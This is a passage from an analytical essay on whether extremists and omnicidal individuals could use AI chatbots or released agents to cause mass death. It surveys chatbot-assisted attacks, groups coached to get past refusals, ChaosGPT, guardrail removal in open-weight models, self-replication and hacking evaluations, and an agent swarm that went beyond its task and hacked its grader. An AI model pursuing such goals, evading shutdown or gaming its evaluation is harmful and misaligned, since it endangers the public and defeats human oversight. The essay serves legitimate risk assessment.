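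The authorities have also changed their terms. In one murder-plot case, prosecutors described 764's members as "racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists" in one document and just as "violent extremists" in another filed later the same day, according to AlterNet. Argentino, drawing on three and a half years of observing the Com, complains in *Beyond the Headlines* that "nihilistic violent extremism" has become a catch-all. The FBI's 1,474 cases are therefore a poor measure of how many people want mass death. Most probably concern people who wanted power over a victim or approval from their friends.

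No Lives Matter, an offshoot of 764, has a more openly misanthropic name and emphasises physical attacks more. The entry *Nihilistic violent extremism* on Kris Yotam's wiki notes that people in these networks may borrow the imagery or tactics of neo-Nazis and Satanists, although authorities regard them as lacking a genuine ideology. Attacks linked to No Lives Matter have mostly been stabbings, which need no money or training and can kill only a few people.

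### Lone attackers and what they give away

A person who acts alone has no accomplices who might talk, but many lone plotters give themselves away. Carus looked into more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century in which people used, acquired or threatened to use biological agents. Only 54 involved terrorists, and just 27 of those were substantiated. Carus describes several cases involving individuals, which suggest that those with real skill tended to have narrow targets.

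Ray Mettetal, an American neurologist, made the poison ricin and stalked a former supervisor who had rated him poorly. An FBI official told the court that Mettetal had enough ricin to kill 3,900 people, but the evidence pointed to only one intended victim. Security guards noticed him because of his clumsy disguise.

Other people threatened mass death without the means to cause it. James Gluck, angry about a zoning dispute and a fine for possessing a dead owl, allegedly wrote to a judge that he could kill 10,000 people. The FBI found a makeshift laboratory but no refined poison. Carus also describes Diazien Hossencofft, who allegedly threatened to give China's government the code for a virus that could kill all but a handful of people. There is no sign that he had such a virus.

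Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist who worked in a laboratory, came closer to combining skill with a wish to threaten many people. In 1995, he used false documents to buy plague bacteria. Prosecutors said that three years later he boasted of having enough anthrax to kill everyone in Las Vegas. Tucker reports that his anthrax was a vaccine strain and that the authorities arrested him because he talked openly about biological terrorism.

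Officials sometimes miss even obvious signs. In 1993 Canadian customs officers searched the car of Thomas Lavy, an electrician, and found guns, 20,000 rounds of ammunition, $89,000 in cash and a bag of powder he said was a deadly poison. They confiscated the bag, which turned out to contain ricin, and left it in storage for nearly two years. The FBI did not arrest Lavy until December 1995, and he killed himself in jail three days later. A magistrate said prosecutors had shown no evidence that he meant to use the poison illegally.

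Research on lone attackers in general also finds that they often reveal their plans. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in about 64 per cent of cases, the attacker had told family or friends of an intention to commit violence. Many, but not all, were socially isolated, and few acted on impulse. Someone who lives alone may still have many contacts online. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) quotes an FBI official's testimony that domestic terrorists most often become radicalised online.

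These signs are easier to recognise after an attack than before one. Suppose ten lone attackers strike in the United States in a year and six of them tell somebody first. If one American adult in 10,000 makes a similar remark without acting on it, there will be 25,000 false alarms and six real warnings. A relative who knows the speaker well can judge such a remark far better than a police force that sees all 25,000.

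Studies of past attackers may also be a poor guide to the newest ones. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025) covers 319 people aged 18 or older who carried out attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. That age limit would exclude many of the teenagers in networks like 764.

### Secrecy, money, patience and skill

The table compares how well each form of organisation has provided four things that a plot to cause mass death would need.

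| Form | Secrecy | Money | Patience | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cell (RISE) | Poor once it recruits | Very little | Months | Student level, with borrowed laboratories |
| Closed community (Heaven's Gate) | Good while it breaks no laws | Steady, from members' work | Decades | Whatever members bring with them |
| Shared label (ITS) | Good, because users need not meet | Each user's own | The label can outlast arrests | Mostly small bombs |
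| Online network (764) | Poor, because of victims and recordings | Little, and little needed | Years, though members come and go | Manipulation, and some hacking in the wider Com |
| Lone individual | Good, except that many talk | Usually personal savings | Sometimes years | From none to a specialist's |

Secrecy and skill are the hardest to combine. A group that lacks a specialist has to find one, and anyone it approaches could report it. Heaven's Gate had the time and discipline to train its own specialists, but such a small sect would have had few candidates. The wider Com can probably find people with computer skills more easily, but 764 rewards members for showing each other what they have done, which leaves evidence for the police.

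A technology that supplied the missing skill would therefore make the most difference to a patient individual who could keep quiet, since they would no longer need to recruit anyone. A closed community could benefit almost as much if its beliefs turned towards harming outsiders. The technology would do less for people who mainly want an audience or power over a victim, because they can already get these without much skill.

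Some lone individuals already escape the trade-off because an employer supplies the means. Bruce Ivins, who had years of training and worked in a government laboratory, was one of them if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Kallenborn and Ackerman apply the same point to AI. If building a superintelligent machine took an enormous data centre, most terrorists could not do it, but a radicalised computer scientist who worked in one might. They add that an attacker could sabotage the safeguards on someone else's system. That would take more technical knowledge than an ordinary bombing, but they suspect that some small cells and lone actors would have enough.

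## Have people with destructive aims turned to AI so far?

Since 2025, several people planning violent attacks have asked chatbots for advice, and at least one of them wanted all life to end. Cases of extremists directing AI agents are much harder to find. The best-known mock release of a destructive agent took place in April 2023, when an anonymous user told an agent called ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity". It searched the web and posted on Twitter.

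### The Palm Springs bombing

Guy Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and wrecked the building. Bartkus was a promortalist. In a recording quoted in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025), he called himself "anti-life" and described fertility treatment as the "epitome of pro-life ideology". Yet he wrote in his manifesto that death should be "preferably peaceful", which Baumgartner (2025) calls ironic in *Killing for Nothing*.

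Bartkus allegedly had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old who shared his views. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* alleges that Park shipped him large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. It also alleges that Park stayed with Bartkus for two weeks from 25 January 2025, and that the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage. Four days after the bombing, Park flew to Europe. Poland deported him to the United States, where prosecutors charged him with providing material support to terrorists. He died that June in an apparent suicide, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Cause of Death Released for Man Linked to Palm Springs Bombing* (2025), so no court tested the allegations.

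According to the same complaint, Bartkus had consulted an AI chatbot three days before Park's arrival, and the saved chats include questions about producing a powerful blast. Bartkus used the chatbot for advice rather than direction, asking it questions and then doing the physical work with Park.

The chatbot probably made little difference to whether the attack happened. *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025) describes an archived channel, apparently the suspect's, with videos going back at least six years. Several seem to show tests of homemade explosives. Park had started buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two men therefore had materials and some practical experience well before the conversation in January 2025.

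The chatbot may still have made the bomb stronger. Bartkus had asked it how to create the most powerful blast, and officials said the explosion left possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California. But without seeing the chatbot's answers, we can't tell whether they contained anything the two men didn't already know.

Park contributed far more than the chatbot did, because he supplied materials and helped with the work. His history also supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's view that accomplices in such a cause are scarce. Park had posted in an antinatalist forum for nearly a decade. In March 2025 he asked there for like-minded people in and around Washington state to join protests or other events, and nobody replied publicly. Still, he and Bartkus were strangers who met through the forums, and their shared belief that humanity should not exist was enough to bring them together.

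### Other attackers who took advice

A 2026 paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also mentions a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

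By comparison, Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone. Even if all eleven of ICCT's plots had happened there that year, they would be only about a quarter of the total. The true share could be higher, because investigators don't always recover a suspect's chats or make them public.

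The deadliest documented case is a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. Associated Press' *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports on chat logs quoted in a lawsuit filing. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the attack because she discussed gun violence, but she signed in with another. According to the logs, ChatGPT repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of mass violence and advised her on avoiding detection in future. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

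Nothing in that account suggests that Van Rootselaar was an omnicidal actor, since fantasies of mass violence are not evidence of a wish for human extinction. The case is relevant because she apparently used the chatbot as a confidant rather than as a source of technical knowledge. Many lone attackers reveal their plans by talking about them. If they confide in a chatbot instead, fewer friends and relatives may hear a warning, although the company that runs it may see one. In this case the company did see a warning and closed her account, but that did not prevent the attack.

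The most organised reported use of chatbots by a violent group comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises a Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They said that both of its main factions had set up special units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. They also said that foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders to use AI, including how to get round refusals. The former members credited AI with stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units.

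Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and former fighters may overrate a tool that impressed them. Some of the advice, or the way the fighters applied it, was disastrous. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one faction used AI to learn a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen of them died in training, and eight made the jump.

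Boko Haram is not omnicidal either, since it wants to rule people. It has used AI for conventional fighting, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. Its experience is still informative about safeguards. The users had coaching, several accounts and time to try again after a refusal, advantages that a lone individual would have to do without or find online.

Tests suggest that a lone individual often wouldn't need them. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning mock attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremism online, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 32 per cent of them produced "genuinely usable" information. (ICCT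 describes the same result as a third of the models giving helpful answers, which is a different claim. If a third of all requests succeed, every model might fail some of the time.)

These tests measure whether a model will answer, not whether its answer would help someone more than a search engine would. They also don't show how many of the people who ask such questions intend to act. As chatbots become an ordinary way of looking things up, more attackers will have used one, just as most attackers now have used the internet, so we should expect the number of cases to rise even if the advice is worthless.

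Asking for information can also expose a plot. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure. According to Europol, their internet searches led to their detection. A chatbot conversation can reveal more than a search, because the user may explain what the information is for.

### Looking for agents under extremist direction

AI companies are well placed to notice an extremist directing an agent, at least when the agent runs on their service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. Violent extremism is not a separate area, though an extremist's activity could fall under several of them.

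None of the operations that CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, highlights from that report suggests a wish for mass death. A Russian-aligned group spied on more than 20 organisations, Chinese undergraduates produced tools for breaking into computers, and people linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters were behind several breaches. Spies and thieves have good reasons to adopt agents early, because they have many targets and can benefit from each success.

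Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the more dangerous users now differ from the less dangerous ones in "orchestration", or how well they organise the model's work, rather than in technical skill. This is worrying if a lack of skill was what held omnicidal actors back, but organising work is difficult too. Poor organisation contributed to Aum Shinrikyo's failure, and an AI agent would not necessarily have fixed it.

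Other official reports add little. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers only two Chinese propaganda campaigns, so it isn't evidence either way about extremists. Europol describes terrorists and violent extremists using AI to make propaganda, recruit followers and do preliminary research for attacks, all of which people can do with chatbots and image generators. Boko Haram's special units were organised, but they too used AI for advice, with members typing questions and fighters acting on the answers.

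The scarcity of known cases is only weak evidence that extremists aren't directing agents. Companies choose which cases to publish, and may not know a customer's motives. They also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI says that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run open-weight models. An extremist with enough technical skill could do the same.

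### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that turned a language model into an agent. On 5 April 2023 an anonymous user posted a video of it on YouTube. The Quint, an Indian news site, lists the five goals the user had set: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

The user switched on "continuous mode", which let ChaosGPT act without asking for approval at each step. The mode came with a warning that the program could "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". ChaosGPT then searched the web for the most destructive weapon available and found articles about the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It also tried to enlist other AI agents to help with research, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI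 to ‘Destroy Humanity’*.

When Vice published its article, the agent's only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes. The experiment succeeded in attracting attention, which may have been its purpose.

ChaosGPT was closer to a public rehearsal than a true release. In continuous mode the user stopped approving individual steps but could presumably still close the program. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, ran on OpenAI's computers, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, so the company could also have cut off access. ChaosGPT had no means of surviving a shutdown.

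The goals suggest that the user wasn't entirely serious. A person who wanted everybody dead would have no reason to ask for global dominance or control over humanity, since nobody would be left to dominate. The user's real motive is unknown. The Decoder called the project a "macabre or entertaining experiment", depending on one's point of view, and people who build such things may also want to test a new tool or warn others about it.

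The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* took ChaosGPT as an example of the serious risks that individual bad actors pose. The episode is poor evidence about bad actors, because the user may not have been one, but it is better evidence that somebody will type in a destructive goal as soon as a new tool makes this possible. The newsletter describes ChaosGPT as one of the first uses of Auto-GPT, and the user needed only a few lines of text, without accomplices or special training.

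### Stunts and sincere attempts

People who start a destructive agent as a joke, a test or a provocation may well outnumber those who mean it. This hardly matters with most weapons, because people who aren't serious give up long before they can hurt anyone. But someone who runs an agent can skip most of the work, and an insincere instruction produces the same text as a sincere one.

Suppose that 100 people each start an agent with the goal of causing mass death, and only one of them is sincere. The sincere user removes safeguards and supplies money, so that attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The other 99 attempts are low-effort stunts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Together, the stunts add about 0.001 to the expected number of harmful outcomes, almost as much as the serious attempt. If better agents raised the chance for each stunt to 1 in 10,000 and left the sincere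 user's chance unchanged, the stunts would account for about nine-tenths of the danger.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that motive would stop mattering only if a capable agent made up for most of the difference in effort between the two kinds of user. ChaosGPT's model was far too weak to do that, and a more sincere user would have achieved nothing with it either.

Even with a much better agent, a joker would differ from an omnicidal actor. A joker usually wants an audience, so other people hear about the agent early and can try to stop it. A joker is also likely to keep the ability to shut the agent down, and would probably do so on seeing real damage. An omnicidal actor would hide the attempt, throw away the passwords and try again after a failure. The most dangerous stunt would therefore be a case of what Torres calls error rather than terror, in which the user gave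 up control to make the performance more convincing, without believing that the agent could do much.

Counts of potential releasers should also include people who would release an agent as a stunt. Someone who would never join a violent group or build a bomb might still think it funny to give an agent a terrible goal, and could do so while hoping and fully expecting that nothing will happen. Estimates based on terrorist attacks leave such people out, and surveys of extreme beliefs would miss them too.

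### Early adoption and familiar weapons

Research on terrorists' use of technology offers some guidance on what serious attackers might do next. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, say the debate over what drives terrorists to innovate is unsettled. They discuss the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment", in which she argues that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap and easy to obtain, use, carry and hide. Such technologies are usually on sale to the public and belong to a cluster of inventions that reinforce one another.

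Small drones fit this description well. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the Islamic State used modified ones against Iraqi and American forces in 2017. Chatbots fit even better, since they cost little and there is nothing to carry. This may explain why Boko Haram adopted them so quickly. Former members described training sessions held between 2023 and 2025, so the first took place within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The study contradicts a common view that jihadists have been slow to use AI for anything except propaganda.

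Attackers still mostly kill with familiar weapons. Of the 45 attacks that Europol counted in 2025, 15 were stabbings, 11 were bombings and seven were arson. Nine of the 12 lone actors who completed an attack used a blade. Europol also found continued interest in drones and 3D-printed weapons, but interest is much more common than use. Attackers may also use new devices to prepare for an attack that they carry out by older means. The New Orleans attacker, for instance, used smart glasses for reconnaissance before he drove a pickup truck into a crowd on New Year's Day 2025.

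If this pattern continues, extremists will first use agents for supporting work such as gathering information, raising money and producing propaganda. Agents already do such work for businesses and criminals, and a user can check the results and correct mistakes. Extremists would release destructive agents later, if at all, because there is no successful example to copy. Stunts are an exception, since much of their appeal is novelty.

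Omnicidal actors may be an exception too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that many terrorist groups depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy, which discourages them from indiscriminate killing. Someone who wants everyone dead has no supporters to lose, and has a practical reason to look beyond familiar weapons because no number of knives or car bombs could kill everyone. The same paper says that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to catastrophic terrorism, and that material and organisational barriers remain even where AI supplies the knowledge.

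Eric Harris and Bartkus, the two known attackers who sought extinction, both chose conventional weapons, and Bartkus had apparently been testing his for years. Their choices are weak evidence of what future attackers will use, because Harris had no AI in 1999 and Bartkus planned his attack in early 2025, when agents were far less capable than they are now.

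## What could a released agent do today, and what stands between it and mass death?

By December 2026, the best AI agents could break into a well-built computer network without human help, at least in a test where nobody was defending it. To cause mass death, a released agent would also need a model that will pursue that goal, computers and money to keep running, and some way of turning access to machines into physical harm. If it was meant to kill everyone, it would also have to outlast the people trying to stop it. There is good evidence about hacking, but mostly just arguments about the later stages.

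### A model that accepts the goal

Someone who wanted to release an agent would have good reason to choose an open-weight model, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines. The best open models are a few months behind the best publicly available closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each leading open model's score on a broad index of tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

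Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in closed ones, and those jumps may explain why Epoch's figure is higher. If a gap of six or seven months persists, then by about May or June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of November 2026.

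Moonshot tried to limit this danger by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because much of hacking is ordinary programming and a model that programs well can also hack fairly well. Removing the material still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, since getting a model to stop refusing can't restore knowledge it never had.

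Refusals are a weak barrier in open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the models' guardrails, and some models have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Those were separate technical tasks, so the results don't show how the model would respond over several weeks to an open-ended instruction to kill people, which is much harder to mistake for legitimate work.

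### Computers and money

A released agent would next need to replicate autonomously, or at least keep itself running once its owner is no longer involved. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested five models on RepliBench, which covers four abilities: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and staying on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task. The models could rent servers and write programs that copied themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting installations. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. It later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

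In 2024 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered what might happen once future agents had the abilities that RepliBench later tried to measure. It found no decisive barrier to such agents spreading on a large scale. Its analysts thought the agents could pay for computers through fraud and make themselves hard to shut down by spreading across hidden sites.

Both studies are now old, and open weights have nearly removed one of RepliBench's four hurdles, getting a copy of the model's weights. Stealing a closed model's weights from the company that owns them would be difficult, but a released agent that runs on an open-weight model can download another copy.

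*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real-world systems during tests of their security skills. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. An agent that can do this by accident could probably find somewhere to run a small program. But the testers supplied the models' computing power throughout, so the incidents are poor evidence that an agent could support itself.

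A large model is also difficult to hide. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, or at least fourteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing it to half the size would still require at least seven. Few hijacked home computers have nearly that much memory, so an agent could use a million of them to send messages or attack websites and still need a data centre to run its model. It could switch to a much smaller model, but it would be less capable.

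Money seems to be the easier problem. In the AI Security Institute's latest hacking test, the typical successful run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours. At that rate, about $11 an hour, running one agent continuously would cost about $96,000 a year. Aum Shinrikyo's fortune, at the lowest estimate of $300 million, could have paid for about 3,000 such agents for a year. An individual with ordinary savings could afford one agent for a few months, after which it would have to earn or steal the money to keep running.

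Open models can be cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much for its model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. But an agent that bought access from Moonshot would lose it if the company closed the agent's account.

### Breaking into systems

The AI Security Institute measures hacking on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company with good security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the designers of Zero Energy did not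 deliberately include one.

The table shows how quickly the results changed during 2026. The Last Ones is an earlier range that represents a small, weakly defended company, and Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
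| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Before April, no model had finished The Last Ones. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through a far harder network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. An unsupervised agent would need to do the same, since nobody else would fix its tools.

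Twelve successes in twelve runs would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, and the test conditions favoured the model. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

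The lack of safeguards matters least here, because a person who released an agent would want a model without them, and would have one if an open-weight model reached this level. The absence of a security team matters more, because real defenders who notice an intruder can disconnect machines and change passwords. An agent trying to avoid notice would have to work more slowly and leave some routes untried.

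Tests on real products give a less one-sided picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how this security company asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the challenges in the top category, "elite". (Irregular's labels are evidently imperfect, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.)

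These results are consistent with a model that can break into many systems but not all. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level at which a model could cause the most serious harm. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only "a high level desired goal". Someone releasing an agent would need it to do roughly that.

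Criminals are already using weaker models successfully. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 that compromised about 400 million records. The attacker gave the AI tasks and left it to work out the steps in between. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed their lower cost largely to freely available hacking programs combined with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. Many organisations still leave well-known flaws unrepaired, so a released agent would not need to be as good as GPT-6.2 Astra to do damage.

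Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most alarming estimate of where this could lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September, discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). News coverage can make this conditional warning sound like a forecast that AI agents will seize the internet within a year.

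Amodei was writing about agents that go wrong by themselves, but his reasoning about their abilities applies equally to agents that somebody releases on purpose. However, his dates, March to September 2027, are for the most capable models, and open models would probably reach that level some months later. He also measured the harm in money, at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, and said it could grow from there. A botnet that controlled much of the internet would be a disaster for hospitals, banks and almost everyone else. Some people would die as a result, but it would not come close to killing most people.

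### From machines to physical harm

The most direct way for an agent to kill people is through machinery that computers control. Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no earlier model had done so. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warned in November 2026 that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Getting into a control system is only part of such an attack, though. Many industrial plants have safety equipment that works independently of the main computers, and staff can often take over by hand. Each plant is also different, so an agent that had learned to damage one would have to start again at the next.

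A biological attack would require more work that an agent can't do on a screen. Lee cites a 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that turning an AI's knowledge into a working weapon would still require specialist expertise and physical laboratory work. An agent can't grow bacteria, so it would have to recruit people to do it, and RISE was defeated when its recruits went to the police. An agent could deceive its helpers about the purpose, approach many more people than a human plotter could, and never lose its nerve. But anyone it approached could still report it, and it couldn't check for itself whether a helper had done the work properly, which Aum's biologists got wrong even though they were in the room.

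RAND has also studied how an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, led the three-person team, which published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. He summarised the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. It tried to refute this by studying three threats, without considering whether an AI would want to use them.

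The team judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, the team thought the explosions, the fallout and the cold, dark years afterwards would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and fires could not produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

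The team considered engineered disease a plausible but very difficult way to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought near-total lethality was probably achievable in principle. Even then, some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

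The third threat was a deliberate change to the climate. Ordinary warming would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, but producing it would still take chemical plants on the scale of a major industry, with workers, suppliers, power and land. Such a project would be conspicuous, and it would have to escape international monitoring for as long as production lasted.

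Vermeer concluded that extinction by AI would be "immensely challenging" but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
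- the ability to carry on without people to support it

An omnicidal actor who releases an agent meets one requirement on this list by stating the objective in a sentence. Researchers who worry about AI systems going wrong by themselves have to explain where a wish for extinction would come from, and many sceptics doubt that it would arise. The other three requirements are as hard to meet as before, and no agent in late 2026 has shown that it meets any of them on the scale RAND had in mind. The Zero Energy result is evidence about the second requirement, but it concerns a company's network rather than an arsenal or an industry.

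RAND's three cases concentrate on particular weapons, perhaps too much, and should not be treated as a complete list. An AI that already controlled governments and factories would not need a perfect pathogen. It could use several methods in turn, order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in many genocides, and take centuries to finish. But an agent that one person has started on rented machines would first have to gain that control, which is the hard part.

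### Whether the agent would keep to the goal

A person who releases an agent can't correct it, so they will get what they wanted only if the agent keeps pursuing it. Even in ordinary use, agents sometimes misread a goal, settle for something easier, or lose track of the goal during a long task as summaries and newer text replace earlier instructions. Researchers call this kind of gradual change goal drift. ChaosGPT, which was told to destroy humanity, put its efforts into tweets and could do little more toward that goal.

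The Hugging Face incident shows that much better agents can also stray from their assigned task. According to Amodei, the swarm attacked targets that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack into the "grader", the program that scored its performance. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Someone hoping to cause mass death would welcome the agents' persistence and cooperation, but the agents put much of that effort into something their developer had not asked for. An agent told to kill everyone might likewise find some way to score itself as successful, or spend years acquiring computers because they would be useful for almost any goal.

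Even a small tendency to drift from its goal would matter if an agent had to run a long campaign. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance each day of keeping its original goal, the chance that it keeps the goal for a whole year is 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or about 2.6 per cent. With a daily chance of 99.9 per cent, it is 69 per cent. Nobody knows the real daily figure, which must depend on the model and the task, and how agents behave over a day or two is little guide to how they would behave after a year.

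Copies could make up for some of this. With a 2.6 per cent chance each, 100 independent copies would have about a 93 per cent chance that at least one kept the goal for the whole year. But copies of one model are not independent, because they would tend to make the same mistakes, and any copy made after the goal had changed would inherit the change. The copies might also begin to work against one another. Drift therefore makes a released agent poorly suited to a project that lasts years, but it offers much less protection against an agent that could do its damage in a week.

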